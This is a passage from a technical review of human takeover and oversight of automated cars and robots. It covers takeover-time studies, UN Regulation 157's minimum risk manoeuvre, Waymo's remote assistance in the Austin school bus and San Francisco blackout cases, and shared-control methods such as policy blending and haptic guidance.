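| Car to driver, while reading | 6.1 s | 3.2–21.0 s |
| Driver to car, no other task | 4.2 s | 2.8–23.9 s |
| Driver to car, in the reading drive | 4.4 s | 2.9–23.2 s |

With seven seconds' notice, a typical driver who was reading in this experiment would have had less than one second left to avoid an obstacle, though this overstates the danger because people hurry when they see a crash ahead. The wide range of takeover times is a problem for any fixed time budget. If a designer plans for the median driver, half of all takeovers will take longer than planned. Eriksson argues for designing around nearly the whole range instead.

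The experiment also measured how long drivers took to hand control back to the car, which earlier takeover studies had neglected. This took about as long as taking over from the car when they had no other task. A driver joining a lane reserved for automated cars may therefore spend 20 seconds in it before the automation takes over.

Eriksson's thesis repeated the test with 12 drivers in a Tesla on two English motorways, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. The median time to resume control was 3.1 seconds, about 1.5 seconds faster than in the simulator, but the slowest driver took 15.4 seconds. The real danger may have made people more alert. The Tesla drivers also had extra training and a control stalk beside the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen. The Tesla drivers remained responsible for watching the road, as at Level 2.

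Eriksson reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times and treats it as strong evidence that simulators show the right pattern. But he sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them. Two sorted lists almost always rise together, so the correlation is weak evidence that the same conditions slow drivers down in both places.

### Comparing 129 studies

Takeover times are hard to compare across experiments because their details differ so much. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

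To find what causes takeover time to change, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study. The table gives the average change. The results for closed eyes and for audible warnings each rest on five or fewer studies.

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Closed eyes, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
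| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound, compared with a display alone | −1.41 s |

A phone in the hand thus slowed people much more than a video on a fixed screen. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers respond later when they have more time (first row), so designers can't treat takeover time as a fixed human limit to measure and build into a car. A driver may take over quickly because they were ready, or only because they were frightened. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates the ability to take over from the motivation to do so.

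In conditions where the average takeover time was longer, times also varied more between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the spread. If a manufacturer adds the same two seconds to every average, that margin will cover fewer drivers in the conditions where the average is long.

The 520 figures are group averages, so they hide drivers who took much longer. Martens and Zhang warn in their slides on the analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. They also note that the analysis covers takeover time, not takeover quality. A warning that makes drivers a second faster looks like an improvement in these data even if those drivers swerve without checking their mirrors.

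### How much notice to give

A more recent review, by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, covers 100 articles and asks how long the time budget should be. It divides the budget into two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver has started to act. The studies in the review recommend time budgets between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from these budgets and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, against an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, most of the warning time should be left for the manoeuvre, although research has concentrated on the time before the driver acts. The average combines studies with different speeds and definitions of success, so it is only a rough guide.

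The review proposes that results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. The evidence for the rise is good, but the evidence for the decline concerns comfort and efficiency more than crashes. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. But preferences differ, and elderly drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. No experiment in the review has measured the whole curve. The best budget presumably depends on speed, since a faster car travels farther in the same time.

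The same team, Liang, Calvert and van Lint, tested the idea of a buffer in a simulator in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). Each of 57 drivers went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and a memory task of varying difficulty kept the drivers busy. They always had seven seconds before they would reach a collision ahead. Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and more worry about an accident.

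Drivers did best, and felt most comfortable, when the buffer was 5 to 6 seconds. But the budget was always seven seconds, so drivers had a buffer that long only if they took over within one or two seconds. The researchers did not vary the buffer independently, so its apparent benefit may arise partly because quick drivers, or drivers in easy situations, perform better anyway.

After each takeover, the drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked. From their answers, the researchers derived a rule: add 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. On average, the rule missed the drivers' stated preferences by 13% less than a fixed seven seconds did. But the time it gives drops abruptly just above 3 seconds, which a smooth formula would avoid. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds,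 while a slightly slower one at 3.1 would get only 8.40.

No participant drove with an adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown. A car could also use one only when it detects the problem early enough. If a vehicle cuts in two seconds ahead, the car has to brake by itself, even if its driver would like more time to take over.

### Evidence that simulators cannot supply

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous event without hurting anyone, but participants know that they are safe and that something will soon happen. In the adaptive-budget experiment, each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A commuter with a reliable Level 3 car might go weeks without an urgent request, and Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice would then apply.

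An on-road study by Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2022), *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, similarly concluded that drivers need repeated exposure to takeovers before they can fully resume control with ease. People who have just bought the car have had the least exposure.

Records from test cars are little guide to how quickly an owner who has been reading would take over. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 real takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These times are short, but Google's figure of 0.84 seconds, which Eriksson's thesis reports, came from professional test drivers who were ready to take control.

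Experiments of this size also cannot show that takeovers are safe. The 57 drivers in Delft completed about 500 takeovers without a crash. By the statistical rule of three, zero crashes in 500 takeovers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 500, even if the takeovers were independent. At that rate, a fleet with a million similar takeovers could have up to about 6,000 crashes. To show that the rate is much lower, a manufacturer would need far more takeovers than any simulator study has collected. Otherwise, the car would need a way to stay safe when the driver fails to take over.

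### The minimum risk manoeuvre

The United Nations (2020) chose the second approach in Regulation 157, which sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, which in effect limited it to motorway traffic jams, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. While the system is on, the car must handle every situation, including its own failures, and the driver must be able to override it at any time.

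A takeover under the regulation goes through these stages:

1. The car issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. It keeps driving and switches off any on-board screen that the driver was using for something else.
2. If the driver does not respond, the warning becomes stronger after at most four seconds.
3. If there is still no response, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It may begin at once if the car has a severe fault.
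4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

Mercedes-Benz, one of the first makers to sell a Level 3 system, gives drivers ten seconds to take over, as Liang and colleagues note in the adaptive-budget paper. Switching off the screens removes the mildest form of distraction in the meta-analysis, but not a phone or magazine in the driver's hands, which slowed people much more.

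For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The demand must therefore come about 19 seconds and 524 metres in advance. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed almost 26 seconds, by which time the car would already have stopped. That would be inconvenient and perhaps frightening, but the car would still be within its limits.

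An unexpected obstacle leaves no time for this procedure. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the crash appeared 233 metres ahead of a car travelling at 120 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 139 metres, so the car could wait less than three seconds for its driver before braking. A ten-second wait would end three seconds after the collision. The regulation therefore requires the car to perform an emergency manoeuvre itself, such as hard braking, when a collision is imminent.

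### Why the fallback matters more than a faster handover

Let p be the chance that the driver responds too late, f the chance that the fallback then fails, and q the chance that a driver who responds in time handles the situation badly. The chance of harm per request is

harm = p × f + (1 − p) × q

Suppose that 1% of drivers respond too late to a takeover request and that 0.1% of the others make a dangerous mistake. Without a fallback, every late response causes harm, so 100,000 requests lead to about 1,100 harmful outcomes. Halving the number of slow drivers reduces this to about 600. A fallback that works 99% of the time reduces it to about 110, even if no driver responds faster. These numbers are invented, but a reliable fallback prevents more harm than halving the number of slow drivers whenever slow responses cause most of the harm.

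The fallback also has to work for a driver who is asleep or ill. Better warnings and longer time budgets can lower p, but no time budget is long enough for someone who will never respond, so a safety case for Level 3 has to rest on the car's ability to stop. The standard definition of Level 3 makes the driver the fallback, and only a Level 4 car must reach safety alone. Regulation 157 moves some way towards Level 4 by requiring a car to stop safely even though it has a driver.

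However, stopping is not always safe. A stationary car in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. If rain or a failed sensor prompted the request, it may also give the car a poorer view of the road during the stop. The manoeuvre needs working brakes, steering and sensors when something has already gone wrong, so its failure rate f may be higher after a real request than in ordinary tests.

Once slow drivers have a good fallback, most of the remaining harm in the example comes from drivers who respond in time and then make a mistake. The minimum risk manoeuvre does not protect someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into an occupied lane, because that person has already taken control. A calm request that gives a reason and enough time to look around may help this driver more. The fallback makes such a request easier because the car no longer has to frighten its driver into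 responding quickly.

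## Remote advice to driverless vehicles

A Level 4 car has no driver to alert, so when it encounters something it cannot interpret, it may request remote assistance from a person in a distant office, who becomes its overseer. This person only advises the car, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a network link. Remote assistance is a step-level intervention because it ends once the person has answered the car's request. Remote driving is a form of intermittent control.

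### From question to answer

In early 2026, seven companies described their remote staff in letters to a US senator. Details differ, but the letters from Motional and Waymo, two robotaxi companies, describe a similar sequence:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as unusual traffic controls where passengers get in and out. It stops, slows down or carries on cautiously.
2. It sends a question, sometimes with a plan for the assistant to approve. At Waymo, software passes the question to a free assistant who is certified for that kind of request.
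3. The assistant looks at the views from the car's outside cameras, then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. It then follows the suggestion, delays it or rejects it.
5. The assistant goes back to the pool and takes the next question, which may come from a different car.

Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the assistant to draw a path around an obstacle. Waymo's car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer, and the company reports that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone responds. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits for a cyclist to cross a suggested route and sets off once the road is clear.

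The assistants do not watch any car continuously. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge found people do badly, but they come to each question without having seen what led up to it, and they have seconds to understand a street they may never have seen before.

### Why network delay favours advice

Delay matters much more when a remote operator is steering than when they are answering a question. A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each correction arrives after the car has moved further. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report on the Senate inquiry from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 mph, a car travels 4.7 metres in that time. With remote assistance, the software that keeps the car in its lane and avoids collisions runs on board,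 so a slow network only delays the answer.

Companies that allow any remote driving therefore limit it to very low speeds. Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive it no faster than 10 mph, at which it travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Waymo's staff have a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training.

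Network delay is a small part of the time a car waits for advice. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", and most of that must be spent finding a free assistant and giving that person time to read and think. Advice is therefore useful for conditions that will last at least several more seconds, such as a lane closure, but it would come too late if a child ran into the road.

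### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on a wrong answer it had received. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear and dry weather, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended the two stop arms on the driver's side. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. Texas law required drivers to stop for the bus.

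The Waymo, which had nobody in it, was travelling east in the left through-lane, towards the bus, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

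These findings are preliminary. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and no later report on the incident had appeared by early December 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman is a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years.

The car had taken the cautious option before it asked for help, and the assistant's answer let it proceed. The assistant probably had less information about the scene than the car did. The car had been there with all its sensors as the other vehicles went by, whereas the assistant saw the street briefly and over a network. A person may still be better at recognising what a flashing light on a bus means, which is why the car asks one. The NTSB has not yet explained what the assistant could see or how the car's software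 weighed the answer.

The Markey report raises two possible explanations: that the assistant had no US driving licence, and that a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely. Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a licence, and those without a US one work in the Philippines, not Michigan. The usual delay to Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds, too short to matter much for a bus standing still to load children, although the connection may have been unusually slow that morning.

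A better rule for using the answer might have prevented the violation. A wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting for no reason, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing. Suppose, for illustration, that the second error is 1,000 times as bad as the first, that assistants are right 99% of the time, and that the chance the signals are active is 50% before anyone answers. The car should then set off only if that chance falls below about 0.1%. One "No" lowers it to 1%, which is still ten times too high, and a second, independent "No" lowers it to 0.01%. The car should therefore set off only after two "No" answers, though one "Yes" is enough to keep it waiting.

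The case also doesn't explain Waymo's other problems with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo described a software fault that caused cars stopped for a school bus to set off again before the bus's signals had ended. So the car in Austin might have left too early even without the assistant's answer. Waymo told the regulator that it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025.

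In November 2026, the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after that update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The regulator will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Remote staff may have played a part in some of them, but the regulator does not assume that they did.

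### When every car asks at once

Requiring a second answer would double the work for the questions concerned, and remote staff can already run short of time. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut electricity to as many as 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* that the cars blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, got in the way of emergency vehicles.

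*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But a car would sometimes ask a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The power failure caused a sudden rise in these requests and a backlog, and in some cases the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the power failure itself. It has not published how many requests there were, how long cars waited or how many stopped, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the blockage the backlog caused.

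A simple calculation shows how such a backlog can form. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. Suppose each answer takes an assistant 20 seconds, so the 70 can answer 210 questions a minute. If each car sends one question an hour, 50 arrive a minute and no car waits long. Now suppose 700 of the cars are in a city without traffic lights, and each sends one question for every two minutes of driving. Those cars alone would send 350 questions a minute. The queue would grow until about half of the 700 were standing still. It would stop growing then only because waiting cars do not send more questions.

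Staffing for the average day therefore gives little protection against an event that affects many cars at once. Adding assistants helps, but a company with enough of them for a blackout would otherwise have most of them idle. Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions from its cars. It had set up the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. On the day, it also suspended the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

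The cars' fallback of stopping to wait was right at the school bus, but not at a junction that a fire engine might need. A car that is waiting for an answer should wait at the side of the road if it can get there, so that it doesn't block other traffic when the overseer is slow to respond.

Koopman and another researcher, Cummings, want robotaxi companies to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure the companies can cope with large failures. In funkyweird's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a repost of a Reuters report, Koopman warns that the same behaviour would have been a problem after an earthquake.

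### What the companies told the Senate

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions, including one about how often their vehicles needed help, which all seven declined to answer. The table combines information from their letters with further figures that some of them gave the senator's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way network delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
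|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
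| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

The Markey report objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its assistants and hold Philippine driving licences. It points out that their location lengthens the network delay by two-thirds. The extra 100 milliseconds hardly matter when an answer takes seconds, but knowledge of local traffic rules could matter. Waymo trains these assistants in US road rules, and a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

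The report also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay is safe for remote advice. Its comparison of the companies' delays with the 300-millisecond figure for remote driving therefore does not show that any of those delays are dangerous. A limit on the total time from question to answer would be more useful, but none of the companies published a worst case for that time.

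Waymo also withheld its records of incidents in which remote assistance played a part, its ratio of assistants to vehicles and its internal rules, all as trade secrets. Only Motional stated outright that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. It also reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That suggests its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but a smaller share does not show that the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

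Waymo withheld the ratio of assistants to vehicles, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty and a fleet of 3,000, an average of one assistant for every 43 vehicles. The website Human Progress takes this as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input.

The staffing figures are weaker evidence than that. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles an hour for each assistant on duty. An assistant who took 20 seconds per answer and never paused could give 180 answers an hour, or one for every 1.9 miles. The true rate is surely lower, because people take breaks and the company needs spare capacity. But the ratio alone is compatible with help every few miles or every few hundred. It does show that 70 people cannot be driving 3,000 cars, and that most cars on the road at any moment are not receiving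 advice.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

In December 2026, Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, announced that its delivery robots in the Gangnam district of Seoul covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, the kind of figure that the American companies withheld. The figure is the company's own, and it released no study with it.

The service began in February 2025 with four robots. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that it now has more than 20, which together travel over 7,000 kilometres a month. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. One operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

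The article's headline presents a share of distance as a share of journeys, which is a much stronger result. A robot that needs help for 16 metres of every 2-kilometre trip covers 99.2% of the distance alone, so a fleet could report that figure even if every delivery needed help. At 7,000 kilometres a month, the remaining 0.8% is 56 kilometres, which would be 2,800 interventions of 20 metres each or 280 of 200 metres. The operator's workload depends on the number of interventions and how long each one takes, and the company gave neither.

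Woowa Brothers attributes the improvement over time to a new monitoring system, which gives operators a specific task when a robot needs help, so they no longer watch every robot continuously. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to collection by the customer fell by 17%. This suggests that the robots did not reduce their need for human help by standing still for longer. However, the company was also updating its maps with data from daily deliveries, so the new monitoring system may explain only part of the improvement.

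A small robot on a pavement can usually stop without endangering anyone, so a slow answer mostly just delays a meal. The Seoul figures therefore show that one person can cover many machines when waiting does little harm, but not that the same ratio would be safe for cars.

### Whether a car can reject bad advice

The companies' main defence is that an assistant cannot make a car do something dangerous, because the car checks every suggestion and may refuse it. May Mobility, Nuro and Zoox all say that the vehicle makes the final decision, and Waymo tests in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. The companies add that their vehicles stay safe even if nobody answers. For example, Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries must be able to reach safety without a response, perhaps by pulling off the motorway.

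The Markey report cites the Austin case against this claim, because the car followed advice that was plainly wrong. The claim and the counterexample partly concern different kinds of advice. If an assistant proposes a path that a cyclist is blocking, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the car requests help because its own evidence is inconclusive, such as on whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

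As with drivers' takeovers, a safe fallback protects against an overseer who fails to respond but not against one who responds wrongly. In the school bus case, it would probably have been safer if the overseer had not replied.

Waymo's broader argument rests on its crash record. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, it reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. Remote assistance was part of the system throughout, so the record includes any harm caused by bad advice. The record is good evidence that such advice has not often led to serious crashes. It is weaker evidence about rare situations, such as school buses loading children, where a violation usually hurts nobody but could kill a child.

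The two sides disagree about the facts on school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break the law there perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Neither published the calculation. Human drivers set a low standard. Five of them passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that put illegal passes in the United States at about 39.3 million in a year.

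Koopman's other criticism, which does not depend on that comparison, is that a company needs clear criteria for when to stop operating, and that people outside the company should have a say in them. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that they would obey the law, and that Waymo refused. That pause would have removed the risk from both the cars' software and the assistants.

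Critics also point to the work that falls to people who never agreed to oversee the cars. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, and that first responders have intervened in at least six similar incidents. If remote help fails, a police officer or passer-by may become the overseer without any training or any way to see the car's planned movements.

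Data that the companies already have could settle most of this dispute. Waymo grades its assistants on correctness and speed but has published neither result. At its scale, even a high score could mean many errors. If Waymo gave 400,000 rides a week and its assistants answered one question per ride, they would still give 400 wrong answers a week at 99.9% accuracy. Most would probably cause a short delay or a detour, and the dangerous ones would be the few that released a car that had been right to stop.

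## Blended and mixed-initiative control of robots and vehicles

A remote assistant leaves the driving to the car. In shared control, the overseer and the agent both steer at once, and a rule combines their commands. The simplest such rule is blending. A person moves a robot arm with a joystick or with their own body, while the robot predicts which object they want and plans its own way there. The arm then carries out a weighted average of the two commands. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, call this policy blending:

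executed command = (1 − α) × U + α × P

Here U is the person's command, P is the robot's, and α is the robot's share of control. When α is 0 the person moves the arm alone, and when α is 1 the robot does. The share can change from moment to moment, usually with the robot's confidence about the person's goal. One simple measure of confidence uses the distance d between the hand and the object that the robot thinks the person wants:

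confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. Suppose D is 60 cm, the robot uses its confidence as α, and the person's aim is 20 degrees off. When the hand is 45 cm from the object, α is 0.25 and the arm moves about 15 degrees off target. At 15 cm, α is 0.75 and the error is about 5 degrees.

Blending works less well if the robot has picked the wrong object. Suppose the person pushes the arm right at 10 cm per second, towards a box, and the robot pushes it left at the same speed, towards a bottle. With α at 0.25 the arm moves right at half speed, and with α at 0.5 it stands still. With α at 0.75 it moves left, closer to the bottle, which makes the robot more confident that the person wants the bottle.

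### How strongly a robot should help

Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* compared two ways of setting α. Eight students used their body movements to control a robot called HERB and tried to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In timid mode, the robot's share grew with its confidence up to a maximum, so the person always kept some control. In aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a minimum. The robot headed for the correct object in half of the tasks, and in the other half for whichever object was closer to the hand, which at first was the wrong one.

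The average task took about 28 seconds, and tasks with a wrong prediction took 30 seconds longer than tasks with a correct one. Aggressive help was faster for every user when the task was hard and the prediction correct, but slower whenever the prediction was wrong. Overall, aggressive help took 19 seconds longer than timid help. The robot's prediction was deliberately wrong in half of the tasks, so this difference is a poor estimate for a robot that is usually right. Some users said that they stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing a mistake, and that they could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

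Samples this small are normal in the field. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024. Forty-one had fewer than two participants, and the median among the larger studies was 10. A study of that size can show which mode people prefer or finish tasks faster with, but it is even less able than the takeover experiments to rule out rare accidents.

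### Two safe commands that combine into a collision

A weighted average can also fail even when the person and the robot each choose a safe path. Suppose an obstacle 1 metre wide stands in front of a narrow robot. The person steers to pass 1 metre to the left of its centre, and the robot plans to pass 1 metre to the right. With equal weights, the robot drives into the middle of the obstacle. If the larger share of control is w, the blended path runs 2w − 1 metres from the centre. It clears the obstacle only if that distance exceeds half a metre, so either the person or the robot needs more than 75% of the control.

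*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) traces the problem to an assumption that the person and the robot will each do only one thing. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) adds that the robot settles on its best plan before it considers the person's command. It therefore cannot choose a slightly worse route that the person would prefer. Trautman's alternative keeps several possible paths for the person, the robot and everything else that moves, and picks the combination with the highest joint probability. In the example, the robot would go left, because that route is nearly as good as its own and fits the person's command.

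A simpler remedy is a guard that ignores unsafe commands. It protects a distracted operator who steers towards something they have not seen, but it also overrules an operator who knows more than the robot. Trautman imagines a robot in a corridor where a crowd is waiting for lifts. The operator hears a lift coming, expects the crowd to clear and steers straight ahead. The guard rejects the command, so the robot moves to the side and the people entering the lift hem it in. These are thought experiments, and Trautman's method would fail in the same way if its model assigned zero probability to the crowd moving.

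Another remedy is to give the operator more control when the robot has several options, such as two ways round an obstacle. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained a rule to do this in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*. Their method represents the options as a probability distribution over directions, in which several separate peaks indicate a decision point. This makes better use of the operator's attention than sharing control equally at every moment, although the operator still has to be ready when the choice comes.

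### Haptic shared control

Haptic shared control lets a person feel the automation's contribution, whereas when software blends two commands, the person sees only the result. A motor turns the steering wheel towards the automation's planned path while the driver holds the same wheel, and the driver can follow the pull or resist it. In the simulations of *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation yields when the driver's steering is enough to avoid an obstacle and steers more strongly when it is not.

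Shared control can make a takeover less abrupt. In a curve, the tyres push the steering wheel back towards the centre and the automation's motor holds it in place. If the motor suddenly stops, even a driver who is ready may steer unsteadily. *Transferring From Automated to Manual Driving When Traversing a Curve* describes a simulator experiment in which a transfer through haptic shared control worked better.

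In *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel (2019) compared abrupt and haptic transfers of control in 600 takeovers by 30 drivers. The drivers played Angry Birds on a touch screen in a moving simulator while the automation drove at a simulated 100 km/h. From time to time a stationary car appeared in their lane, and they had 5 or 7 seconds' notice to steer round it. The automation kept full control until they steered or braked. In the abrupt version it then stopped steering. In the haptic version it continued with a weaker torque that guided the driver into the next lane, and the driver could keep this guidance, switch it off or return to automated driving.

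With haptic guidance, drivers steered out of line with the stationary car earlier, with less sideways acceleration, and their position varied less, but they passed closer to the car. This may be because the guidance always followed a four-second lane change. Drivers with 5 seconds' notice reacted after about 2 seconds, so they reached the stationary car before the planned lane change was complete. They also pushed against the guidance more than drivers with 7 seconds' notice did. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, conclude that the guidance slightly hinders drivers in taking the path they prefer, and recommend a planned path that adapts to the situation.

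Four collisions occurred in the abrupt condition and one in the haptic condition. This difference is not good evidence of a safety benefit, because in all five cases the driver had failed to react in time, and the guidance began only once the driver reacted. With 300 takeovers in each condition, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 38% of the time. A logging error also weakens the comparison. Of the 150 abrupt takeovers that should have come with 7 seconds' notice, 45 came with only 5, and van Dintel analysed them as 5-second cases. The experiment is therefore evidence only that haptic guidance steadies a driver who has responded.

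Guidance also becomes a burden when the automation is wrong. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) simulated a driver who saw an obstacle that the automation had missed. The more authority the automation had, the harder the driver had to work against it and the worse the car avoided the obstacle.

### Assistance that distorts its own limits

Some designs set the automation's authority from measurements of the person, such as workload. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, point out that faulty assistance changes the pilot's workload by changing how the aircraft moves. A controller that adjusts its limits to the new workload may then keep permitting the faulty assistance. The robot arm whose confidence rises as it pulls towards the wrong object has a similar problem.

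Their solution is to run a model of the same pilot and aircraft without any assistance alongside the real flight. They define workload as

workload = (pilot's command)² + (rate of change of the command)²

and take its permitted range from the unassisted model, which a fault in the assistance cannot affect. Another limit keeps the real flight close to the modelled one. At each moment, a filter chooses the assistance that satisfies all the limits and is closest to what the automation proposed. Zero assistance always satisfies them, so the filter can switch the automation off whenever nothing else is acceptable. In simulations of an F-16 holding its pitch under four severe kinds of unsafe assistance, the workload limits stayed where they should be.

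The guarantee depends on the human's ability to control the vehicle alone. Uzun and Yildiz represent the pilot with a simple linear model and assume a well-trained person who can fly the aircraft stably without assistance. Switching off the assistance is a sound fallback for such a pilot, but it is the most dangerous choice when a driver is playing a game or has fallen asleep.

### Switching modes on a search robot

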